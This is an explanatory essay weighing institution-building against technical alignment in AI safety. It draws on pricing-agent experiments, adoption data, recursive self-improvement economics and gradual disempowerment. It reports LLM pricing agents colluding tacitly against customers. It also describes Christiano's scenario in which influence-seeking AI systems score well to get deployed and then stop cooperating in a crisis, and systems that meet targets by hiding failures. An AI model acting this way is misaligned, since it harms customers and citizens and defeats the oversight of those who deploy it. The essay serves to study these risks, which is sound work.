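# Institution-building or technical alignment: where AI safety should put its effort

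## What the dispute is about

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Much of its research is on technical alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that their developers or users intend. Some writers think this emphasis is wrong, or at least lopsided. They expect AI to change society gradually as it is adopted across the economy, so they think safety will depend mostly on laws, markets, public bodies and the rules under which AI systems deal with one another. Critics answer that such rules won't hold if the AI systems they govern deceive people, collude or ignore the rules. The two sides disagree about how AI will develop and about where additional researchers and funding should go.

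### A pricing agent that does its job

An experiment with a simulated market illustrates the disagreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated two firms and had a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, set each firm's price. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, both models set a price, simulated customers bought accordingly, and each model then saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The models could not communicate in any other way. Their instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention cooperating with a competitor or punishing one.

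Economists compare prices in such a market with the Bertrand–Nash price, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price alone. Garra (2026) rebuilt the same market in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* and puts that price at about 1.47 for a product that costs 1 to make. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.93. The models in Fish and colleagues' experiments set prices above the Bertrand–Nash price, and under one version of the instructions the two firms together earned nearly as much as the monopolist would have. Fish and colleagues ran those experiments with GPT-4 in late 2023 and early 2024, and they report that the result holds with the much newer GPT-5.2.

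Each owner asked for profit and got it, and the customers paid. So what needs fixing, the agent or the rules of the market?

Starting with the agent has some merit, because small changes in the text it is given change its prices. When the instructions mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually brings more sales, prices fell but stayed above the benchmark. Fish and colleagues also rewound finished runs and replaced a model's working notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price rose by an average of about 5 per cent of the monopolist's markup. A developer could presumably train some of this away, but the owner has little reason to ask for that, since the owner gains from the high price.

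The market's rules have a gap here. Collusion in the legal sense requires an agreement, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains, so prices that algorithms reach without communicating are generally lawful. The algorithmic pricing cases that have reached US courts involve people who made an agreement first, such as poster sellers on Amazon who agreed on prices and then wrote code to implement them.

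Garra tried both remedies. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices, but not all the way to the benchmark. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits, which made overcharging unprofitable, brought prices close to the benchmark, and adding a seller that behaved at random lowered them further. These results favour changing the market's rules, but the remedies had less overcharging to correct because Garra used a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, that overcharged less to begin with. Even under the instructions that encouraged high prices, only about 5 per cent of its runs exceeded the monopoly price.

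### What the words mean

Whether the pricing agent counts as aligned depends on whose goals it has to serve. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define alignment as making a system behave well by the values of another entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. If that entity is humanity as a whole, the pricing agent is not aligned, because its customers are part of humanity. Technical alignment in the narrower sense concerns only the goals and limits of developers and users. In that sense, the agent is aligned if its owner wanted only profit, but not if the owner also meant to compete honestly. An owner who did mean to compete honestly may never find out that the agent is misaligned. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether its pricing help would lead to collusion, it assured them that it would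 not.

Some of the dispute is therefore about what "alignment" means. The narrow sense is more useful for discussing the rest, because under the broad sense almost any social problem involving AI is an alignment problem, which leaves little to disagree about.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles, with some means of enforcement, that shapes what people, firms or AI agents do. Institution-building means creating or strengthening such rules and the bodies that apply them. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Aligning a system with its user does not by itself prevent misuse, because the system will serve a criminal as faithfully as anyone else unless the developer has set limits and the system keeps to them against the user's wishes.

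Developers align today's language models in stages. They first train a model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents, which gives it knowledge but does not reliably make it follow instructions. They then train it further by rewarding responses that people would be satisfied with. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Fish and colleagues cite for GPT-4 and Gemini, people compare answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed for its Claude models, the developer writes down principles and a model judges answers against them, so much of the feedback comes from AI. Developers also test models before release, for instance by trying to provoke dangerous answers, and retrain them if they do badly. Most of this work examines how one model responds to one request. A pricing model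 could do well on it because each price it sets might look acceptable on its own.

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments for institutions usually contain some mixture of these:

- Alignment is not sufficient for safety. Serious harm could follow even if every AI system did what its developer or user intended.
- Alignment is not necessary for safety. Good institutions could keep people safe even from systems that pursue the wrong goals.
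- The next person or dollar should go to institutions.

The pricing agents illustrate that alignment is not enough, and few people in the field would dispute that. When Stephen Casper published an essay in 2025 urging the field to put institutions first, a commenter who works on alignment replied that practically every alignment researcher they could think of also talks about governance and competitive races.

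It doesn't follow that alignment is unnecessary. The same commenter pointed to laboratories that study dangerous viruses under containment that is too weak. Better equipment won't help if nobody makes the laboratories use it, but no one concludes that inventing it was a waste of time. Casper replied that developers are, more likely than not, already good enough at alignment. This is a weaker claim than the one in the list, though the two are easy to confuse. On this view, safety may need aligned systems, but present methods will probably supply them. The commenter expects future systems to be far harder to align, so the two disagree about a technical forecast at least as much as about institutions.

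Where the next dollar should go depends on how much it would improve the chance of a good outcome, not on whether alignment alone is sufficient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good outcome requires both aligned systems and working institutions, with independent chances of 50 and 80 per cent. The chance of getting both is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent. Perfect alignment would raise that only to 80 per cent, so alignment is not sufficient. Still, adding ten percentage points to the chance of alignment raises the total to 48 per cent (0.6 × 0.8), while adding ten to the chance of working institutions raises it to 45 per cent (0.5 × 0.9). If both improvements cost the same, the money should go to alignment. If the starting chances were swapped, it should go to institutions, even though alignment would be just as necessary.

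Someone can think alignment is essential and still want the next researcher to work for a regulator, because they believe alignment already has plenty of people. To justify that choice, they need to estimate how good alignment and institutions are now and how much effort it would take to improve each. In practice, their chances of success also aren't independent, because a rule achieves less when the agents it covers can hide what they do.

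### Rules for firms and rules for agents

The word "institution" also covers two different things. Competition law, licensing bodies, auditors and courts govern people and firms, and they affect an AI system only through its owner. For example, a court fines the merchant, who rewrites the agent's instructions or switches it off, and the price falls.

Other rules govern AI agents while they interact. An online marketplace's software could monitor prices and, when an agent overcharges, cut its earnings or block the price. Garra's damages rule works this way because it changed the agents' profits during the run. *Institutional AI* (2026) also governs agents as they interact, using public "governance graphs" for language-model agents in another simulated market.

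Rules for agents can act as fast as the agents do, and a designer can test them in simulation hundreds of times, which no legislature can do with a statute. But someone has to be willing to adopt them. A marketplace operator that takes a percentage of every sale may be content with high prices, in which case a law for firms is needed to make it act. Evidence about rules for agents is a poor guide to laws for firms, and vice versa. A simulation in which a penalty curbed coordination between two sellers doesn't show that a parliament would pass that penalty, and a record of well-enforced audits wouldn't show that agents had stopped coordinating.

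### Where the institutional view comes from

The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of the argument in 2009, after a workshop where most of two dozen experts had agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought they had missed the main point. He suggested that people forced to emigrate would look for a country that wanted their skills, sold good things cheaply, and kept theft and violence in check, rather than choose one by its answers to a survey of values. He thought people should judge robots the same way. While robots are roughly as able as humans, capable and law-abiding ones make the best trading partners, whatever else they want. Once robots are vastly more able, humans become like retirees in a foreign country, who have little labour to sell but have property to live on, and they are safe as long as the robots respect property rights. Hanson hoped the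 robots would keep the peace with humans through the same law they used to keep peace among themselves.

Readers objected that powerful robots could exterminate everyone. Hanson replied the next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, that a majority could already rob or kill its retirees and doesn't. He argued that such an attack is hard to organise, and that everyone who joins in has to wonder which group comes next. It is harder still when the victims have friends, customers and relatives throughout society, so he wanted robots integrated as fully as possible. One reader answered that genocides have not been rare over the past two centuries.

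The reply also assumes, as Hanson says himself, that robots gain power gradually and peacefully and respect the law at each step. Engineers who could guarantee that would have done a good part of the alignment researcher's job. Hanson argues that incentives would do much to keep robots law-abiding, as they do with people. It is hard to know whether incentives would still bind systems that no longer need human cooperation. The comparison with retirees doesn't settle this, because the people who refrain from robbing retirees expect to grow old too.

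In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler challenged a different assumption, that advanced AI will be a single mind with its own goals. He proposed thinking of AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task for a client. For example, an AI translator might draw on superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry, but its task is only to turn one text into another, and planning for the future of the world would not improve the translation. Developing new services is itself a service. On this view, AI could speed up AI research enormously without any system rewriting itself, because research breaks down into separate jobs such as designing training methods, building benchmarks and laying out chips. People may still choose to build agents as products.

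Drexler's approach moves much of the safety problem from the inside of a system to the arrangement of many systems. Developers can freeze and test each release, and they can use one service to criticise another. Drexler still expected criminal use, unpredictable failures and economic disruption, and he expected them sooner than most people did. He saw continuing value in research on agents, but argued that highly general, self-transforming agents would offer no compelling value. Developers have since gone some way in the direction he thought unnecessary. Fish and colleagues describe current systems as built to excel at tasks that users delegate in full. However, a pricing agent is still a long way from a machine that redesigns itself, and Drexler did foresee that firms would hand over tactical decisions in markets because they needed speed.

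A year later Critch and Krueger asked what happens when many people delegate to many systems. They observed that most technical safety research dealt with one human and one AI system, and argued that this arrangement would not last. As soon as one person can hand an important task to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, its creators may disagree about how to use it, and selling copies of it or imitating it will be profitable. They call this the multiplicity thesis. The pricing experiment, with two owners and two agents, is close to the smallest case of it.

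Critch and Krueger take seriously the possibility that ordinary diplomacy and law could handle the result. They cite the Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Their counterexamples are the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the trading algorithms of competing firms sent the US stock market into a sudden plunge, and the First World War, in which generals had not adapted to the machine gun. They decline to predict which precedent will apply and recommend preparing early, largely through computer science. The 29 research directions they examine include methods for letting several parties share control of a system. They are therefore asking technical people to work on what is usually an institutional problem, so their agenda doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute.

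Several lines of work revived the view in 2025 and 2026. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) argued for treating AI as the latest in a line of hazardous technologies, with a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation and expert bodies that audit models. She and a colleague had reviewed 383 peer-reviewed safety papers and found that very few dealt explicitly with human extinction, while about two thirds proposed or tested practical safeguards. The review stops at November 2023, and a count of papers can't show where the largest risks lie, but it suggests that published safety research was broader than its public image. Experiments also became cheap enough for a single researcher to test market rules on working agents, where Hanson had to reason by analogy. Garra's series cost about 100 dollars in computing fees.

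Lawyers have also returned to Hanson's theme. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that present law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking even though both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. They are concerned with AIs whose interests conflict with those of humans, so they see the law as protection in case alignment fails. The pricing agents require new rules even though their owners would consider them aligned.

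## How AI spreads through an economy, and whether it arrives at one moment

Hanson's argument only works if robots gain power gradually. Most later arguments for putting institutions first similarly depend on AI changing the economy widely, one product and one workplace at a time, before any single system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no settled definition, but most definitions describe a system that outperforms people at a wide variety of tasks. Gradual change would let regulators see problems appear and respond to them, but they may not have time if the change comes out of a few laboratories within months.

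The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case for the gradual view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean a tool that people can keep under control and whose large effects take decades to arrive. Electricity and the internet are normal technologies in this sense, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

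### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide what people loosely call AI progress into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, and Narayanan's slides on the essay give the example of an editor that helps programmers write code. People and firms then adopt the product and, over a longer period, reorganise their work around it. Diffusion is the spread of the technology's use across firms, households and public bodies.

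Invention can move quickly, but it needs hardware and money, and researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks, the approach behind today's language models, for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Chu and Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have a harder time gaining attention in fields that publish more papers.

Products take longer to develop because mistakes in the real world can have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became superhuman at chess within hours by playing against itself, and losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which supplied better data. That process took more than two decades because developers could not put unsafe cars on the road in large numbers to learn faster.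 Many products also depend on knowledge that employees have never written down, so developers may have to acquire it sector by sector, or even firm by firm.

Adoption is slowest where errors do serious damage. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimates of whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old methods. This caution is reasonable. A sepsis-detection tool from Epic, a hospital software company, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

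Reorganising work can take a generation. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

Adopting AI doesn't require rebuilding a factory, and a new model can reach billions of devices on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that availability is different from use. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

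A more serious objection is that capable AI might shorten the later stages itself, by building the products and redesigning the work. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes both the slow diffusion and the speed limits. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis, helps show where the two sides disagree. On the gradual view, people have to deploy each generation of AI widely before the next can be developed, because deployment supplies the experience that the next one needs. Some people on the other side think that a superhuman coder would have learned general skills, such as planning, that let it advance in other fields without much feedback from them. The history of electricity can't settle this, because dynamos didn't help design factories, and no one has yet observed an AI system good enough to test it properly.

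### Would AGI be an event?

*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), by the same two writers, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable and has immediate effects. The writers expect neither to be true of AGI. A much improved version of o3, OpenAI's newest model when they wrote, might satisfy several definitions of AGI. It could beat anyone at chess, for instance, by downloading a chess program. But it would probably still fail at many real jobs, and employers would still have to find useful products, train their staff and change their procedures.

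In 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor object that whether a system meets this definition depends on the state of the world, so no one could establish it by testing the system in a laboratory. However capable an AI system is, it can't outperform medical researchers if society won't let it run large experiments on people. The set of economically valuable tasks also changes, because once a task becomes cheap to automate, it loses much of its economic value and people turn to tasks that machines can't yet do.

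People can reject the idea of a threshold without thinking AI is weak. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), fully accepts the idea of very powerful AI but sees it as a continuum with no single point of arrival.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue there is no critical point at which humanity loses the ability to stay in control. They distinguish a system's capability, or how well it solves the tasks it is given, from its power, or its ability to change its surroundings. In their view, power depends on the access people grant, such as internet accounts or authority over staff, and people can always grant less. The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a system has only the access people chose to give it. A system that can break into other computers has some power nobody granted. Whether it uses that power depends on how it behaves and on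 how well people have secured those computers.

Séb Krier reaches a similar conclusion by considering who pays for AI. The podcast page *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM* lists him as Google DeepMind's policy lead for AGI, speaking in a personal capacity. In a post that a blog reprinted as *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025), he describes AGI as many systems, models and products that join existing markets and bureaucracies. Customer demand and running costs shape these products, so he expects many specialised systems of different sizes. He thinks governing them would be a continuing political struggle across many sectors, and that a single regulator for "intelligence" would make as little sense as one for "the economy". In another set of notes, Krier (2025) adds that people overrate individual intelligence, because most innovations come from cooperation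 and competition, and even a brilliant model has a limited budget and can take in only so much text at once.

This updates Drexler's account of AI as a collection of services, and it describes today's market well. But demand is a poor safeguard. In the pricing experiment, the owners' demand for profit led the agents to overcharge. Demand also doesn't guarantee that every important system will be narrow, because AI companies are themselves customers for AI and badly want systems that can do AI research.

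### What the adoption figures count

Surveys of AI use give very different totals because they count different things. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the developer Simon Willison charted the results released on 22 October 2026. The Bureau originally asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. The share that did rose from 3–5 per cent in late 2023 to 7–13 per cent in September 2025, depending on firm size. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function. In the October 2026 release, 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees reported some use, compared with 23.8 per cent of those with 20 to 49.

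If the two series are joined, adoption at large firms appears to roughly triple in a little over a year. Much of that jump could come from the new wording, so the comparison isn't useful. Within the new series, which starts in February 2026, the shares have risen steadily. This suggests that adoption isn't stagnating, but the question only measures whether somebody at the firm used AI during the previous two weeks.

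Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years, and the executives expected an average gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three. The paper dates from early 2026, so the responses predate the strongest current models.

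Small firms show a similar gap. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports an August survey by Goldman Sachs of 2,473 alumni of its small-business training programme. Some 86 per cent used AI, up from 56 per cent in 2024, but only 18 per cent of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations. People who took a business course are unlikely to be typical owners. About 74 per cent of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on employees' use of it. If that is common, even workplace rules, the simplest kind of institution, are lagging behind AI, although firms are integrating it fairly slowly.

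AI has spread furthest into daily work in software, but even there output figures are hard to interpret. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, collects the available measurements. Anthropic reports that the amount of code each of its engineers merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Its staff estimated that its Mythos Preview model increased their productivity about fourfold. That is half the eightfold rise in code, and Cunningham and colleagues consider even that very likely an overestimate. A wider survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Lines of code measure activity, and some of the extra lines may do little for people who use the software.

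The diffusion account predicts these gaps between use and results, but they aren't evidence against a sudden change later. Even if AI were about to transform research inside a few companies, executives in Germany and owners of small American firms would probably answer much as they do now.

### When AI does AI research

Most of the obstacles that slow the spread of AI are weaker inside an AI laboratory. The laboratory uses the tools it develops, so it has no cautious customer to persuade, and its staff already know how to use them. Many experiments run on computers and give a clear result within days, and no regulator has to approve each one. If AI changes one line of work abruptly, AI research is a plausible candidate, and faster progress there would produce better AI for everything else.

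There are signs that this is under way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic study comparing how well its models and human researchers make research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both companies are describing their own products, and the share OpenAI reported could have been very small to begin with.

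An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so strongly that capabilities rise far faster than before, needs more than AI that contributes to research. It doesn't even follow from full automation, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues, a group made up mostly of economists, ask when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in the number of human researchers or the supply of computing. They work with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. In their notation, progress accelerates by itself if

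(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1.

To estimate the return to research, they divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when training a model to a given level takes less computing. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the last term at about 6.5. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives roughly 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent, or the loop fades.

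Nobody has measured the response of research effort well. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If productivity really rose fourfold over those 16 points, the compounded gain was about 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be strengthening.

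This reassurance is fragile because both the 9 per cent estimate and the threshold are uncertain. The estimate comes from a fourfold gain that is probably too high, and it covers only people's tasks, which are just part of what goes into research. Both facts suggest that the true figure is lower. But the estimate is also an average over a period in which the models went from being of doubtful help to being heavily used, so the figure by the end of that period may have been much higher. The threshold assumes threefold annual growth in efficiency, a 2024 estimate for the main stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth for the whole process. With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. Research effort has probably been growing faster as well, which would push the threshold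 back up. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for ruling out an acceleration.

Even a strong feedback loop could stall. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and no further improvement to that process can bring it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Experiments may also need more computing as research advances, and building and running chips takes money, electricity and political consent. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

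An acceleration might also stay narrow. The loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, a task where a computer can quickly check whether a change worked. Software and mathematics could advance quickly while medicine, law and management progress at their usual speed. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Both camps would then be partly right, since economic statistics would change slowly while the most advanced systems changed very fast.

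Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the speed of research doesn't matter much for safety, because AI brings benefits and harms mainly when people deploy it. But a laboratory that gives thousands of AI agents access to its own computers has deployed them, even if it has sold nothing. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they concede that they could be wrong about self-improvement, which might have some sudden effects even if AI spreads slowly, and that the world needs early warning of it.

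Forecasters disagree widely. In a METR pilot study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple its pace by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. The study and Clark were forecasting different events, and neither event would by itself amount to an intelligence explosion.

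### What the pace implies for institutions

The pace at which AI changes an economy is weak evidence of how much damage one system could do, so we can't infer from gradual change that safety work should focus on institutions, or from sudden change that it should focus on alignment. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers accept their economics but reject their views on safety, and they explain that the two rest on different arguments. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic writing as oliviahelens argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

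Their forecast is also a median, given without probabilities, so someone who accepts it still has to prepare for faster outcomes. It helps to consider each possible pace alongside each view of how dangerous AI is.

The case for building institutions is strongest when change is gradual and no single system can do catastrophic harm. Harm then comes from many ordinary deployments, such as pricing agents and faulty hospital software, and regulators can learn from early cases. After the flash crash of 2010, for example, regulators introduced new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers that halt it automatically. Alignment still matters, but firms have commercial reasons to pay for much of it, since a product that ignores instructions is hard to sell.

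Individual AI systems may be dangerous even if the economy changes gradually. The obstacles that slow adoption then give less protection than they seem to, because they apply to people who want to use AI responsibly at scale. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack doesn't have to train staff or get an institution's approval. Society does get some time to prepare between when a leading developer first has a capability and when it becomes widely available. Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, and wants society to use it to build defences, many of which don't need AI. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour building resilience over trying to stop the technology from spreading. Resilience is a society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm without relying on every AI system being safe. But the buffer doesn't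 protect against the first system to have the capability. During that interval, the developer's own model is the one that could do the damage, so its alignment and containment matter most before the public has seen it.

Fast change would strain institutions differently if no individual system were dangerous. Wages, markets and the balance of power between companies could shift before a legislature had time to respond. Cunningham and colleagues warn that political elites might use a temporary gain in power to capture the institutions meant to restrain them. Aligned systems would not prevent any of this, since they would be serving the people who gained. Rules that act automatically, or that a legislature passed in advance, would still work at this speed. Fast change can even make inspection easier if it takes place in a few companies with large data centres, because inspectors would have far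 fewer sites to visit than if AI were spread across offices nationwide.

The case for putting effort into alignment is strongest if change is fast and the systems are dangerous. Regulators can't learn from early mistakes if one of them may be a catastrophe, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a sudden rise in capability leaves less time for both technical and social safeguards. But someone still has to notice the acceleration, and someone needs the authority to slow it while researchers test the new systems. Cunningham and colleagues list data that would help outsiders judge how close a self-sustaining acceleration is, including how much computing companies spend on AI that does research and what share of technical advances AI produces. Almost nothing about that spending is public. A reporting requirement could change that, but it would have to be in force before the acceleration began.

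## How obedient AI systems can still harm people through the economy

A slow transition gives people time to deal with the harms of AI, but not everyone has a reason to. Firms adopt AI when it's profitable, and some of the costs fall on others, as they did on the pricing agents' customers. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Several writers argue that obedient AI systems could produce externalities much worse than high prices, eventually leaving most or even all people without influence over the economy and the state.

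### A sensible choice for each bank

Suppose 100 banks each spend $10 million a year on staff who look for fraudulent payments. (The figures here are invented.) An AI system would do the job for $4 million. It would clear payments quickly and meet the legal minimum, as the bank asks, but it would miss some frauds that experienced staff catch. The banks contribute equally to a fund that reimburses victims, and each bank that switches to AI adds $12 million a year to the fund's claims.

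A bank that switches saves $6 million and pays only a hundredth of the extra claims, or $120,000. That holds however many other banks have switched. The yearly cost to one bank looks like this:

| | It keeps its staff | It switches to AI |
|---|---|---|
| No other bank has switched | $10m | $4.12m |
| All the others have switched | $21.88m | $16m |

Each bank therefore does better by switching, but once all have switched, each pays $16 million for what used to cost $10 million. Competition adds to the pressure, because a bank that keeps its staff has higher costs than its rivals and may have to charge customers more.

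Aligning the AI system more closely with the bank that owns it wouldn't change any number in the table. The system could explain the problem to the bank's board, and the board would still save money by switching. If each bank had to pay for the claims its own system caused, the decision would change, because the bank would pay $12 million to save $6 million. The banks might agree on such a rule, because they all lose without it. But if there were no fund and customers bore the losses, all 100 banks would gain from switching and would have good reason to lobby against the rule.

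### Why states and firms need people

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a whole society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They use the term to mean a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces the human work and participation that economies and states depend on. This can happen without any AI system seizing power or even seeking it.

The argument starts from what powerful organisations currently need. A firm needs workers, who can resign or strike, and customers, most of whom live on wages. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and it struggles to govern people who refuse to cooperate. So firms and governments have selfish reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content, beyond what the law or voters require.

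AI weakens the economic reason first. If an employee costs $5,000 a month and an AI worker of similar ability costs $1,000, a firm with $10,000 a month can employ one person and five AI workers, while a rival with the same budget can run ten AI workers. Investors will prefer the rival, even if they have nothing against employing people. As more firms follow the rival, workers lose their wages and their ability to pressure employers by withholding work.

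Once a government is funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, it also has little incentive to represent citizens whose work no longer funds it. If machines also do the work of soldiers and police, it needs fewer people willing to carry out its orders. Politicians may keep their formal powers while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and administer them. Oil exporters give a rough idea of what happens when a state doesn't depend on its citizens' work, and their outcomes differ. Several Gulf monarchies tax their citizens lightly and allow them few political rights, while Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one.

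Culture is the least obvious part of the argument. In the past, a group whose beliefs stopped its members from working or raising children tended to shrink, so the customs that survived mostly allowed people to stay alive and productive. If AI does the work, a group could prosper even if its beliefs were terrible for its members. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an August 2025 post that rejects much of the paper, calls this a great point.

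Losses in each of these areas make the others harder to reverse. Workers who lost out in earlier economic changes could vote for labour laws, and voters whom politicians ignored could strike. Gradual disempowerment weakens both remedies at once. Firms with large profits and few employees can lobby for laws that favour automation. AI also gives the state unprecedented influence over what people believe and do, which makes it harder for them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues think these losses would be global and permanent and could plausibly end in human extinction, since people need a lot of resources to live well and would have no way to claim them. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough.

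The economic step has a gap, because people get income from what they own as well as from work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Those owners would also decide what most culture is about, since producers have to please whoever has money. This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone loses influence, but it doesn't apply to people who own very little. If a household gets 80 per cent of its income from wages and 20 per cent from savings, its savings would have to earn five times as much to make up for losing the wages. A household without savings can't replace its wages this way, no matter how fast the economy grows.

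*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises gradual scenarios, including those by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI would keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. AI companies sell to consumers and to firms that sell to consumers, so a collapse in household incomes could cut off the revenue that pays for the next model. A government facing mass unemployment might also stop this advance to protect itself.

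### Bad targets and competitive pressure

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control six years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He observed that machine learning is best at goals that people can measure over short periods. For example, an AI system can learn by trial and error to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but it can't learn that way to help them work out whether the candidate would bring about the kind of society they want, because no quick measurement shows whether it succeeded.

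Society would therefore become very good at meeting targets that only approximate what people care about. A police force might reduce reported crime and increase people's sense of security, at first by preventing crime and later by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Investors who wanted their money to do good might end up with advisers who persuade them that it has. For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the system became more complicated, they would need AI to fix these problems too, and they would have to train that AI on something measurable. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time.

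The second part of his account describes a more abrupt failure. Training selects systems that score well, and a system that seeks influence has reason to score well because doing so gets it deployed. Such systems would behave usefully for as long as that helped them gain influence. Then, during a war or a serious cyberattack, a few might stop cooperating, and the disruption would spread and cause many others to fail.

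Christiano introduces both parts as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", so his essay is mainly a case for technical work. But the problem in the first part isn't purely technical. If a ministry tells its AI system to raise the public's sense of security, and the system does so by burying complaints, it has followed its instructions. Better alignment would help if the ministry wanted real safety and had described it badly, but not if it mostly cared about the statistics.

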